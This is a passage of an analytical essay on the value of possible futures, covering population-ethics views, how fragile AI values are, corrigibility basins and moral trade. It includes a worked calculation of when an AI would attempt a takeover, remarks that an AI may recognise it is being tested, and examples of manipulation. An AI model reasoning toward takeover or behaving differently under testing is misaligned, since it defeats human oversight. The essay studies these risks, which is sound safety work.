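Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill regard it as a major problem. It is a problem for a view that claims to be impartial, but it should trouble someone less if she wants humanity to do well the way a mother wants her family to do well, without claiming that only her family matters.

People who accept such a view still have to decide how to combine good and bad things. They could subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to what is left. Or they could apply one curve to all the good things and another to all the bad things, and only then subtract. The choice matters a great deal. As an illustration, let one unit be as much good as there is in common-sense utopia, or an equal amount of bad, and let the value of x units be

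f(x) = x / (x + 1)

One unit is then worth 0.5, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose one group has ten happy worlds and one miserable one, and another has five happy worlds and no misery. Subtracting misery from happiness before applying the curve gives f(10 − 1) = 0.90 for the larger group and f(5) = 0.83 for the smaller, so the larger group is better. Applying separate curves to happiness and misery gives f(10) − f(1) = 0.41 for the larger group and still 0.83 for the smaller, so the larger group is much worse.

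Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate curves for good and bad things at least as natural, but such curves make a view extraordinarily sensitive to bad things. Suppose people settle all 10^22 stars, and everything is wonderful except for one part in 10^22. The bad things then add up to one star system's worth. With the curve above, the future gets almost 1 for its good things and loses 0.5 for its bad ones, which is half of all the value there could be. If one part in a million were bad, it would lose almost 1 and be worth about as much as extinction. To show how strict the standard is, they put the world's total wealth at $400 trillion. One part in 10^22 of that is about four millionths of a cent.

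Subtracting first avoids this problem, since a future with a small proportion of bad things is still close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this produces an easygoing view, but object that it can make tiny changes far too important. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and enough happy galaxies to balance them exactly, its total value would be zero, no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great, even though the million galaxies of misery remained.

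A reader of MacAskill and finm's summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows with the population but levels off. Adding one happy star to millions of galaxies would hardly change either the average or the population, so the overall value would not change suddenly. MacAskill called this neat and said that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the basic idea. But he said the view would still have to count only humanity's contribution, and that the value of one group would depend on how many others existed. He also thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

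That last problem affects any view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth minus 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best, and anything riskier would be worse than extinction. Limiting how bad a future can be also creates problems. In a world already near that limit, astronomically more suffering would barely count, so a little extra happiness could seem to justify it.

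The serious problems with easygoing views don't settle the matter, because fussy views have serious problems too. Linear views imply that near-certain extinction is preferable to common-sense utopia, and separate curves imply that a tiny amount of misery can spoil a universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill rule out each easygoing view because it has a consequence that is hard to believe. Someone who finds the consequences of fussy views even harder to believe could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill's strongest point is that nobody has managed to state an easygoing view that avoids hard-to-believe consequences.

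### What to do when unsure

Someone who can't decide between these views might try to give each of them some weight. The scores alone don't determine those weights, because setting the best future at 1 and extinction at 0 assumes that every view has equally much at stake. Oddly, this assumption makes a linear view lose influence when people discover that there is more to gain. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe within reach is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this made any project of a known size a tiny fraction of the best feasible future, so someone using the scores as they stand would have had to give that view less than a billionth of its previous influence over what to do.

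Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the method used to combine different views about value. In their example, a cautious option has a 90% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They divide their confidence equally between a linear view, a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. If one averages the scores, the cautious option is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about minus 333, almost entirely because the worst future scores minus 10,000 on the view without a floor.

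They prefer two other methods. One adjusts the views so that the typical difference between possible futures counts equally on each, which makes the options look about equally good, with the cautious one slightly ahead. The other compares the views two at a time and looks for points of agreement. For instance, the linear view and the view with only a ceiling can agree on how bad suffering is. This method makes the ambitious option look far better. Under both methods, the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view, so fussy views tend to have the most influence on choices about how much good to aim for.

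A note to the essay gives a reason to doubt even this. Someone with a linear view cares most about situations where people could create enormous or perhaps infinite value. If this universe isn't one of them, she should perhaps have little say over what people do in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are right to avoid strong conclusions here, because their own example shows that the method can reverse the ranking of a cautious plan and one with a 20% chance of extinction, so it is not yet a safe basis for choosing between them.

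### Whether the best future is a useful yardstick

A low score can give the wrong impression of a future, because it compares that future with the best one and doesn't measure how good it would be to live there. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that describing a world as worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one makes it sound barren and hollow. That world might be a common-sense utopia, where joy, freedom and discovery are real and could far exceed those in all of human history so far.

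This clears up one misunderstanding, but such a low score still means that the wonderful world is worse than a gamble with a tiny chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. People who object to calling that world nearly worthless may be objecting to this ranking, not just to the wording. Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that nobody should take the gamble, their critics can deny that it is worth hoping for.

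In the thread, Moorhouse also describes a much less demanding view. Someone might want her own part of the universe to go well and ask only that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. She could then expect others to control nearly everything and still think the future great. Moorhouse suspects this view is harder to defend than it looks, but he doesn't consider it hopeless. It would suit people who want a small, safe share for humanity, provided they could be confident that nothing repugnant would happen outside it.

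Another participant accepted that the target was narrow but questioned whether people should aim at it. He compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse parts of the sea, rather than an expedition to one island. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably miss the island, he asked why people shouldn't improve the ship and head for somewhere very good that is easier to reach.

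Moorhouse accepted much of this. He agreed that how well life goes along the way matters whether or not we reach a great future, and that the value of the whole journey may depend on the path taken. He thought it plausible that the plan with the greatest chance of a great future could be a bad one, such as handing all power to one group and hoping that it makes the right decisions. He saw aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for doing the most good on average, which people should drop when it leads to bad plans.

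Whether steady reform or a more ambitious project is better can depend on a small difference in the project's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is on course to be worth 0.10, and that steady reform would certainly raise this to 0.12. The ambitious project has a 1% chance of raising it to 1 and otherwise changes nothing, so the future would be worth 0.109 on average. Reform is then better, even for someone who cares a great deal about the best futures. With a 3% chance of success, the average would be 0.127 and the project would be better. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, which is a practical reason to favour improvements that people can check as they go.

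Moorhouse hopes that the two approaches will usually recommend similar things, since preventing a few people from gaining all the power looks good on both. The participant answered with a problem from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. The nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal, just as climbing the nearest hill can take a climber farther from a mountain, and people then have to choose between them. For example, secure ownership of digital minds could make human life safer and richer for a century while making it much harder to grant those minds any rights later.

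*Skepticism about Unconstrained Utopianism* questions the practice of describing a morally perfect society and using it as a preliminary blueprint for political design. The criticism has less force against Moorhouse and MacAskill, because they do not offer a blueprint. MacAskill says that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. If only a few futures come close to the best and nobody knows which ones, that is a reason to avoid irreversible decisions.

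### People who care mainly about those alive now

Much of the argument has little force for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. The resources of twenty billion galaxies couldn't make those people's lives much better than the resources of one planet could, at least if their lives are about as long as lives are now. For her, common-sense utopia might be close to the best possible outcome. She has more reason to worry about extinction, and MacAskill agrees that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

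Someone who judges the future by how good it is for people now alive can redo MacAskill's comparison between preventing catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives. Her answer depends on V, the value she expects the future to have if humanity survives, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and an ideal future is 1. If S is the chance of survival, removing all risk of catastrophe adds (1 − S) × V and making every surviving future ideal adds S × (1 − V), so the two gains are equal when V = S. With MacAskill's 80% chance of survival, she should see more to gain from preventing catastrophe if she puts V above 0.8, and more to gain from improving the future if she puts it lower.

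With V at 0.9, preventing catastrophe would add 0.18 and improving the future would add only 0.08. But survival doesn't guarantee anything like common-sense utopia. If she thought that a small group would probably own the AI systems and leave most people with little money and no say, she might put V at 0.5. Improving the future would then add 0.40, and preventing catastrophe 0.10. Like MacAskill's own calculation, this one leaves out how hard it would be to do either.

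Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that his views on which problems his colleagues at Forethought should study rarely depend on the very long run, because these problems "could matter enormously within our own lifetimes". This reasoning is most convincing for the control of AI and the concentration of power, which would directly affect people now alive, and least convincing for population ethics and the settlement of distant galaxies, where nearly everyone affected has yet to be born.

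## How closely AI values must match human values

Developers probably won't manage to give a powerful AI exactly the values people would want it to have, so much depends on what happens if its values are only nearly right. People now alive would be the first to live with such an AI. The outcome could be almost as good as with a perfect match, it could leave people safe and comfortable but without something essential, or it could be a disaster.

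### Why a small omission could ruin a future

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to revise their morals. He doesn't need the future to look human, and would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. He fears that the galaxy would be dull if the goals shaping it didn't inherit human morality in this way.

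To show why, Yudkowsky imagines minds with nearly all human values. One lacks only the dislike of repetition, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they reflect anything real. It feels as though it has made discoveries, found love and helped its friends, but it has done none of these things. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

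He says there is more than one piece whose loss alone would be fatal, but he doesn't say this of every piece. Sympathy, boredom and consciousness top his short list of qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He added that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. His claim therefore allows minds to differ enormously, as long as they share the essential qualities.

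A superintelligence would find it pointless to replay one experience forever only if it had some standard by which this was pointless, and Yudkowsky thinks the human dislike of repetition is a peculiarity of evolution. Someone new to a town has a practical reason to try several restaurants, because one of them may be better than her current favourite. Once further searching isn't worth the trouble, the efficient policy is to eat at the best one every night, but people get bored and go elsewhere anyway. Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful and then stick with the best thing they had found.

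A reader of his work replied that competition would keep the environment changing, so minds would have to keep learning and would need something like boredom. This may be right where minds compete. But an AI could study its rivals with endless curiosity and still use its leftover resources to repeat the same experience.

Yudkowsky doesn't want to freeze present values either. He argues that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard, and that the standard people care about so far exists only in human brains. If AI replaced that standard with another, nothing would be left that wanted to restore it.

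### Leaving something out and getting the balance wrong

How bad a near miss is depends partly on the kind of mistake. As an illustration, suppose that a good future needs happiness, friendship, discovery and variety in equal amounts, and is worthless if any one of them is missing. If a, b, c and d are the shares of resources that go to each, its value could be

value = 4 × (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)

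Equal shares give a value of 1. The table shows what happens if an AI gives variety too small a share and divides the rest equally among the other three.

| Variety's share, compared with what it should be | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| The right amount | 1 |
| Half | 0.94 |
| A tenth | 0.68 |
| A hundredth | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0 |

An AI that cares half as much as it should about variety still produces a near-best future, and one that cares a tenth as much as it should produces a mostly-great one. Only an AI that leaves variety out entirely loses all of the future's value, and that result assumes that the four goods are worthless without one another. If each good were worth a quarter of the total regardless of the others, leaving out variety would lose no more than a quarter of the value.

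A different mistake can be harmless at first and ruinous later. Suppose the AI knows about all four goods but measures success by adding up their shares, with friendship weighted 1% more than the others. When the shares are equal, adding predicts the effects of small changes very well. If the AI can move only a tenth of all resources towards friendship, the value falls from 1 to 0.98. If it can move everything, it puts everything into friendship, and the value falls to 0. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people target it.

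Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore most plausible for an AI that pursues its values to the extreme. Carlsmith thinks that constantly picturing AIs as paperclip maximisers makes the argument look stronger than it is, because paperclips are very far from human values. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of what these words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its values before the results became terrible. It might also follow rules about how it treats people, or get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources. Some researchers have looked for ways to build AI that pursues its goals less relentlessly, but Carlsmith describes this literature as small.

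### Many AIs instead of one

The argument is also easiest to make about a single AI that controls everything. Many people feel that a world with many AIs would be safer, even if none had quite the right values. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, several might divide it up and fill their shares with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. Having several AIs helps if at least one has good values, or if they restrain one another in a way that happens to protect what people care about.

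One of Carlsmith's readers objected to this kind of worry. If adding powerful beings with different values always made people worse off by their own standards, ordinary population growth would too. But he doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of influence. In a larger population, trade and invention make up for each person's smaller share.

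Another reader answered that this works because most people care about one another at least a little. If the population grew only by adding people who would steal and lie whenever they could get away with it, everyone else would have good reason to be alarmed.

### How a mismatch affects the AI's own choices

Fragile values could be a problem before any AI has taken power. Just as people wouldn't like what the AI would do with the universe, the AI might dislike what people would do with it. Carlsmith notes that this gives the AI more reason to try to take over.

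Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it thinks a future under human control would be worth 0.99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it thinks that future would be worth only 0.01, a 2% chance is enough. Getting an AI's values roughly right could therefore make it much safer to live with, even if nobody would want it to control the future.

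This protection disappears once an AI is certain to win. It would then gain by taking over even for the last 1%, unless it objected to seizing power or to the steps required. People can also give an AI more reason to leave them in control by credibly promising to share resources with it, because the future under human control would then contain more of what it wants.

### Two extremes or a wide middle

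If nearly every near miss ended in disaster, the future would probably be either wonderful or worthless. In 2022, Soares published rough guesses that come close to this pattern. He sorted possible futures into seven groups and guessed how likely each was in several situations. The table gives his guesses, converted from odds to percentages, for the situation in which humanity somehow never builds superintelligence but keeps control of its part of the universe.

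| Outcome | Meaning | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it | 7% |
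| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0% |

Soares thinks superintelligence removes most of this middle ground. He thinks a utopia would be practically certain if people solved every problem involved in aiming it at what they would ideally want. But he expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland by default.

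He guesses that most alien civilisations would do better, producing futures somewhere between pretty good and "meh" by human standards. Aliens would have evolved, as humans did, and similar pressures might have given them some of the same values. Developers train AI mainly to be capable, and he thinks this is much less likely to produce anything humans would recognise as good. He also thinks consciousness depends on accidents of evolution. If developers built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, he thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

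Soares himself says these numbers are off-the-cuff, and they depend heavily on how alien AI turns out to be. His reasons for expecting a middle ground with aliens would also apply to AI if learning from human writing gave it some human values. He also compares AI that people have aimed at an ideal with AI that has badly missed it, but an AI that faithfully carries out whatever tasks people give it fits neither description. People could use such an AI for centuries without doing anything about the suffering of wild animals or the treatment of digital minds, because not enough of them asked.

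*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, a short essay, argues that much of the probability lies between the two peaks of a bimodal forecast, one near 0% of the possible value and one near 100%. It predicts something more like the present world, a compromise among many groups with different interests. One reason is that AI may improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI may also be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else. The essay also predicts that trade with AIs will be easier than many people suppose.

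The remaining reason is the most relevant to near misses. According to the essay, aligning AI is fairly likely to be easy, but humanity is somewhat unlikely to use AI to pursue an extremely ambitious moral goal. Its example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. On this view, developers could succeed at making AI do what people ask, and the future could still fall well short of the best because people asked for ordinary things.

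The essay calls this a "quick and dirty list" and doesn't say how much each reason should count. A gradual start also doesn't guarantee a mixed result, because competition or slow errors in AI's values could later push a compromise to one extreme. But the essay does identify a way to get a middling future without any technical failure, and Soares's near-certainty of utopia doesn't account for that case.

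A forum commenter described a different and worse middle outcome, in which AI keeps people alive but shuts them out of some important part of what they value. He pictured alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a region of these near misses. He thought that many parts of human value were so essential that losing one or two would make life bad. An AI might, for example, protect everyone's health and comfort perfectly but never let anyone take a serious risk. Yudkowsky uses the same idea that value is fragile, but here a near miss leaves people alive with bad lives. An AI that kept people alive but was wrong about what they need could even be worse for them than one that killed them quickly.

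The dispute affects what people should work on. Under Bostrom's Maxipok principle, people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this would be justified if likely futures fell into two extremes of value, but rejects the principle because many actions could greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. Someone who expects many likely futures to fall between these extremes has more reason to keep improving an AI's values even after they are good enough to avoid catastrophe.

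### How a near miss could correct itself

All of this assumes that an AI keeps the values it starts with. If it could recognise mistakes in its values and wanted to fix them, developers would only have to make its starting values close enough to human values for it to correct the rest. Researchers call the range of starting values that are close enough a basin of attraction, because values that begin anywhere inside it move towards the same point, as water runs to the bottom of a bowl.

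Christiano believes there is a broad basin around corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it and to help them do so. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent given a distorted version of its developer's values will probably pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the developer's preferences. Even if it doesn't fully know what those are, it at least knows that she would like its understanding to improve. So it asks questions, accepts her corrections and builds a successor that understands her better, and the successor does the same.

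*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable AI will correct itself if its values start close enough to human ones. The AI would work out that it needs to learn what people value, or read the suggestion in the research literature. The essay sets three conditions for this self-correction.

- The AI must be willing to change its own values, and keep being willing after many changes. It can't use its present values to decide whether to change them, because they will always favour staying as they are.
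- The changes must aim at what people want. The AI has to understand that people would like it to share their values, which is easy, and it has to care, which isn't.
- Each round of changes must bring the AI closer overall without first carrying it out of the basin. This is a large research project, so the AI and the people working with it must be capable enough to do it.

The essay then sets out the reasoning an AI would ideally follow. The AI is a finite part of the world, so it makes mistakes, some of which may be in its goals. Living things get their purpose from evolution, and the things they make get their purpose from their makers. The AI's purpose is therefore whatever its designers intended, or should have intended had they made no mistakes. An AI that accepts this has a reason to find out what its designers really wanted.

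The essay's argument is weak where it moves from an AI's purpose to its motives. An AI could understand exactly what its designers intended and not care, just as people can decide not to have children even though evolution favors reproduction. The essay acknowledges that the process works only if the AI already cares about human wishes. Its argument gives a well-meaning AI a good reason to keep learning, but it can't make an indifferent AI care about those wishes.

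Correction also has to outpace new mistakes. For illustration, suppose an AI's values start 20 points away from what people would want after careful thought. In each round, people and the AI remove a fifth of the remaining error but introduce 1 point of new error:

next error = 0.8 × current error + 1

The error falls from 20 to 17, then to 14.6, and eventually settles near 5. If the people doing the correcting are easier to mislead, so that each round removes only a tenth of the error and adds 2 points, the error stays at 20. If each round removed slightly less or added slightly more, the error would grow. In practice nobody could measure these numbers, because that would require already knowing what people would want after careful thought.

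### When the people doing the correcting are wrong

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether people's own values are self-correcting. A corrigible AI moves towards the wishes of the person supervising it, but those wishes may be distorted. She may give too much weight to the religion or ideology of her time, dislike hearing arguments against her moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with her. She may also make innocent mistakes about new and dangerous choices, such as which changes to her own mind are safe or how to treat a message that an AI has designed to persuade her.

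The AI and its supervisor will therefore end up with good values only if there is a second basin of attraction around human values. Wei Dai points out that this weakens Christiano's argument. If people's values reliably correct themselves, an AI that tries to learn those values directly might also end up with good values even if it learns them slightly wrong at first, and corrigible AI loses some of its advantage.

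One reply was that the basin may be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. People who reason well can recover from being badly wrong about a particular moral question, because good habits of thought help them find their mistakes. Bad habits of thought are harder to recover from. An AI that tried to work out values in roughly the way careful people do might therefore correct itself even from a poor start. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. By his generous count, about three people were then working full time on how AI should handle such questions.

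A second commenter thought that mistakes like these would be catastrophic only if they became permanent, and that corrigible AI is useful because it leaves room to change course. Wei Dai disagreed, arguing that a supervisor who doesn't want to hear criticism could use an obedient AI to make her errors permanent. An AI that had learned her values might at least let other people inspect what it had learned, notice that she refused to listen to objections, and do something about it.

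Manipulation makes the problem worse. In a crude case from the same discussion, an AI that must do what humans say installs devices in their brains that make them ask for paperclips. Almost anyone would object if they heard the plan beforehand, so an AI that understood people at all would know it was wrong. The same commenter was more worried about a slippery slope, in which AI changes society a little, the next generation grows up in that society and approves the next change, and the cycle repeats. Nobody deceives anyone, and every step seems reasonable to the people alive at the time. After several generations, everyone might be lying in bed without complaint, with an electrode in the pleasure centre of their brain. He thought it would be astonishing if such a process could end in only one place.

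He suggested a test for hard cases. If a change would leave humans unable to survive as hunter-gatherers, people should treat it as damage and distrust the approval of those who have undergone it. The people with electrodes would clearly fail this test. But someone who needs insulin would also fail, because she would die without modern medicine, and her moral judgement is as good as anyone's. He proposed the test only as an occasional tie-breaker, and even then it seems to identify dependence more reliably than bad judgement.

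An AI whose goal is to learn what people value must also decide whose values to learn and what counts as careful thought. If it treats its developers' views as humanity's, it may skillfully correct itself towards the wrong goal. In a discussion of Soares's guesses, one participant endorsed Yudkowsky's proposal to start by giving every human equal weight. The participant also predicted that starting from his own brain alone would eventually give the same answer, partly because he would want everyone else to count. If he is right, a mistake about whose values to learn would do little lasting harm. Carlsmith considers the belief that people would converge in this way convenient and so far undefended.

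Another participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's question doubted that any of this should change what researchers do. In their view, researchers should try to build AI with values as close as possible to human ones whether the basin is wide or narrow, and a wide basin just means that more attempts will succeed. This is fair advice about what to aim for, but it is less helpful for deciding when an AI is safe enough to give real power, because that depends on how wide the basin is.

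### What a model's behaviour reveals about its values

An AI's conduct is much easier to check than its values. A developer can list the actions an AI agent may take and test whether it keeps to them, but nobody can write down everything that makes a future good.

Even when an agent fails such a test, developers learn little about what it values. An AI may exceed its instructions because it misunderstood them, is too eager to finish a task, or wants something its developers would hate. The same action could come from any of these causes, which call for different remedies.

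Good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of an AI's values for a similar reason. Suppose an AI doesn't dislike repetition. As long as people keep asking for new songs and ideas, it will supply them, and no test of its helpfulness will reveal the missing value. The omission would matter only when the AI decided what to make. Developers can invent tests in which it seems to have that freedom, but a capable AI may realise that it is being tested.

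Running many tests doesn't solve this either. If an AI passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from its ordinary work, developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. An AI doing a million tasks a day could then still fail at nearly 3,000 of them. The estimate also applies only to work like that in the sample, and the sample can't include running a civilisation that doesn't exist yet.

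An AI may also have no settled values for a test to find. An honest and considerate employee may never have thought about whether digital minds deserve rights. Her employer can't infer from her excellent record what she would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and she doesn't know either. The same is true of an AI, which may also reflect much faster than people can follow. It is therefore especially useful to test whether a model accepts correction, including when it has argued that the correction is a mistake. However, this test is easier to pass while people can still switch the model off.

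## Whether a society can find and reach the best futures

Even if AI reliably does what people ask, the future still depends on what they ask for. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a rare outcome can be likely if something steers towards it, so people could reach a near-best future even if very few futures come close to the best. Hardly any way of shaping a lump of metal produces something that can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Wings also evolved more than once without anybody intending it, because natural selection favoured animals that could fly.

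Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two main ways a society could reach the best futures. Nearly everyone might come to agree on what is best and pursue it, or a minority might do so and bargain with the rest. They find the second more promising. Working through these arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value below 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%.

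### Whether people would come to agree

For the first route to work, most people with power would have to be right about what makes a future good, care enough to act on it, and be willing to change their aims. Someone who works to help the poor may be doing what is best, but she might carry on in the same way even after learning that something else was better. Philosophers say that such a person doesn't pursue the good "de dicto", meaning whatever turns out to be best. Some readers of the essay's drafts were so confident in this route that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was best and then want it.

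History gives some reason for optimism. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved. The World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more as they industrialise. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

But people today judge this record by today's values, so naturally history seems to them to have moved in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, more authoritarian values might have spread, and people might now regard those as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform may also have played a part. In 1890, after the American government had pressed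 the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Even if the progress was real, its causes may not help with the problems that remain. Groups that suffered discrimination could often protest, strike and persuade others. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of those things. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who don't exist can't object to not existing. The record is also much more mixed on some views. A utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible could regard smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from past progress, though the end of legal slavery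 shows that powerful people can come to reject something that benefits them.

### What AI advisers could change

Philosophers may have made slow progress because human brains are bad at philosophy. Bostrom has suggested that even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it. Superintelligent advisers could do much better, and could work out what a person would think after millions of years of reflection. They could also settle factual disagreements that people mistake for moral ones. For example, two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may actually disagree about what the effects would be.

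More thinking could also lead people to disagree more. Forethought argues that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, and compares people's moral views to two walkers who start from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, and they may later alter their own minds and consult AI advisers with very different personalities.

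If there are objective moral truths, reflection might lead everyone to the same beliefs. But the truth could be strange and demanding, and people might ignore it or prefer not to hear it, as some already do with arguments for giving to charity. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why everyone would come to agree. Even two people who both wanted the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which experience was best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that expecting shared human preferences to settle this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The comparison assumes that near misses are worth little. If each person thought the other's favourite experience was 90% as good as her own, neither would lose more than 10% of the value by accepting the other's choice.

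People might also reject their advisers' conclusions. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it. A woman buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless impartial reflection she would give the money to strangers instead, but she will probably still buy the present.

Wealth could make people more generous, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself gives up little by helping others. So far there isn't much sign of this among the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence about how people would behave if they were millions of times richer than people are today, but they might also find new things to want for themselves. Someone might want a second thousand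 years of bliss as much as the first, or want to collect galaxies. Altruists could gain influence by saving while others spend, but selfish people can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before the savings have time to grow.

Even a society that would eventually agree might never get the chance to act. It could go extinct, or let competition decide its future. Some false ideas might spread so well, and be so hard to give up, that people never escape them. Early decisions might also rule out the best futures before the society agrees.

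Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a society would reach the best future if nobody aimed at it. Goodness might grow as a side effect of self-interest, as wealth did when most of the people who helped create it were mainly trying to earn a living. But self-interest gives people a reason to improve their own lives, not to create happy strangers, and it may even give them a reason to create miserable digital servants.

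### Trade between people who disagree

The second route needs only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to reach the right values and want to use most of their resources to promote them, because they could then trade with everyone else. In ordinary trade, a collector who badly wants Roman coins showing Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have his money. Moral trade works similarly. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

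To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two equally powerful groups must decide what to do with 20 billion galaxies. The first loves natural environments near home. A largely wild Milky Way would give it 99% of what it wants, and the other galaxies together would give it the remaining 1%. The second group wants as many flourishing lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If the groups split every galaxy in half, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, the first gets 99% of what it wants and the second gets all but one part in 20 billion.

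A small minority can gain from trade too. Suppose the second group owns just a thousandth of every galaxy. Its piece of the Milky Way is worth

0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, or 0.099%

of everything the first group wants. The first group gets the same value from 9.9% of all the other galaxies, so it might pay up to that much for the piece. The second group could then end up with as much as 10% of those galaxies, a hundred times its original share. How much it actually got would depend on the bargaining.

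Groups can also gain by trading if they differ in how long they will wait or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes the same resources can serve different groups' values. For example, a group that values only bliss and a group that values wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise. AI negotiators like those Krier proposes might find many more such deals, and superintelligent ones might write contracts that nobody could break.

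### Where trade fails

Trade helps much less when both sides want the same thing. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their favourite kind of mind may do no better than divide the galaxies between them, unless some compromise mind is nearly ideal for both. Groups with very similar values can have the most trouble. Two religions may agree that worship matters most, but if they worship different gods, each may gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

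If a view holds that value keeps growing with resources, its success therefore depends heavily on how much its supporters own at the start. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a hundred has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in ten of the people whose wants grow without limit. Everyone outside this group might sell distant galaxies at low prices, but altruists would have to bid against the other nine-tenths of the group. Altruists also disagree with one another, so supporters of the correct view might get much less than a tenth of the resources.

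Concentrated power is another obstacle, because supporters of a minority view have nothing to trade if none of them hold power. Suppose one person in a hundred would come to hold the right values. If a million people chosen at random share power, some of them will almost certainly hold those values. If only ten people chosen at random share it, the chance that at least one of them will hold those values is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Majority rule can also block good trades, since a majority might ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously.

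Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the conclusion that someone who expects little agreement should seize as much power as she can. They compare two worlds. In the first, almost nobody would ever agree with her. If she has a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold, then by their assumptions she gains only about a millionth of what she would get by controlling everything. In the second, many people would eventually agree with her, and the future might be worth 0.1 if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then achieve just as much, and they think a dedicated person could do better than that. The comparison doesn't cover someone who already runs a leading AI company or a powerful state, and whose chance of gaining far more power is much better.

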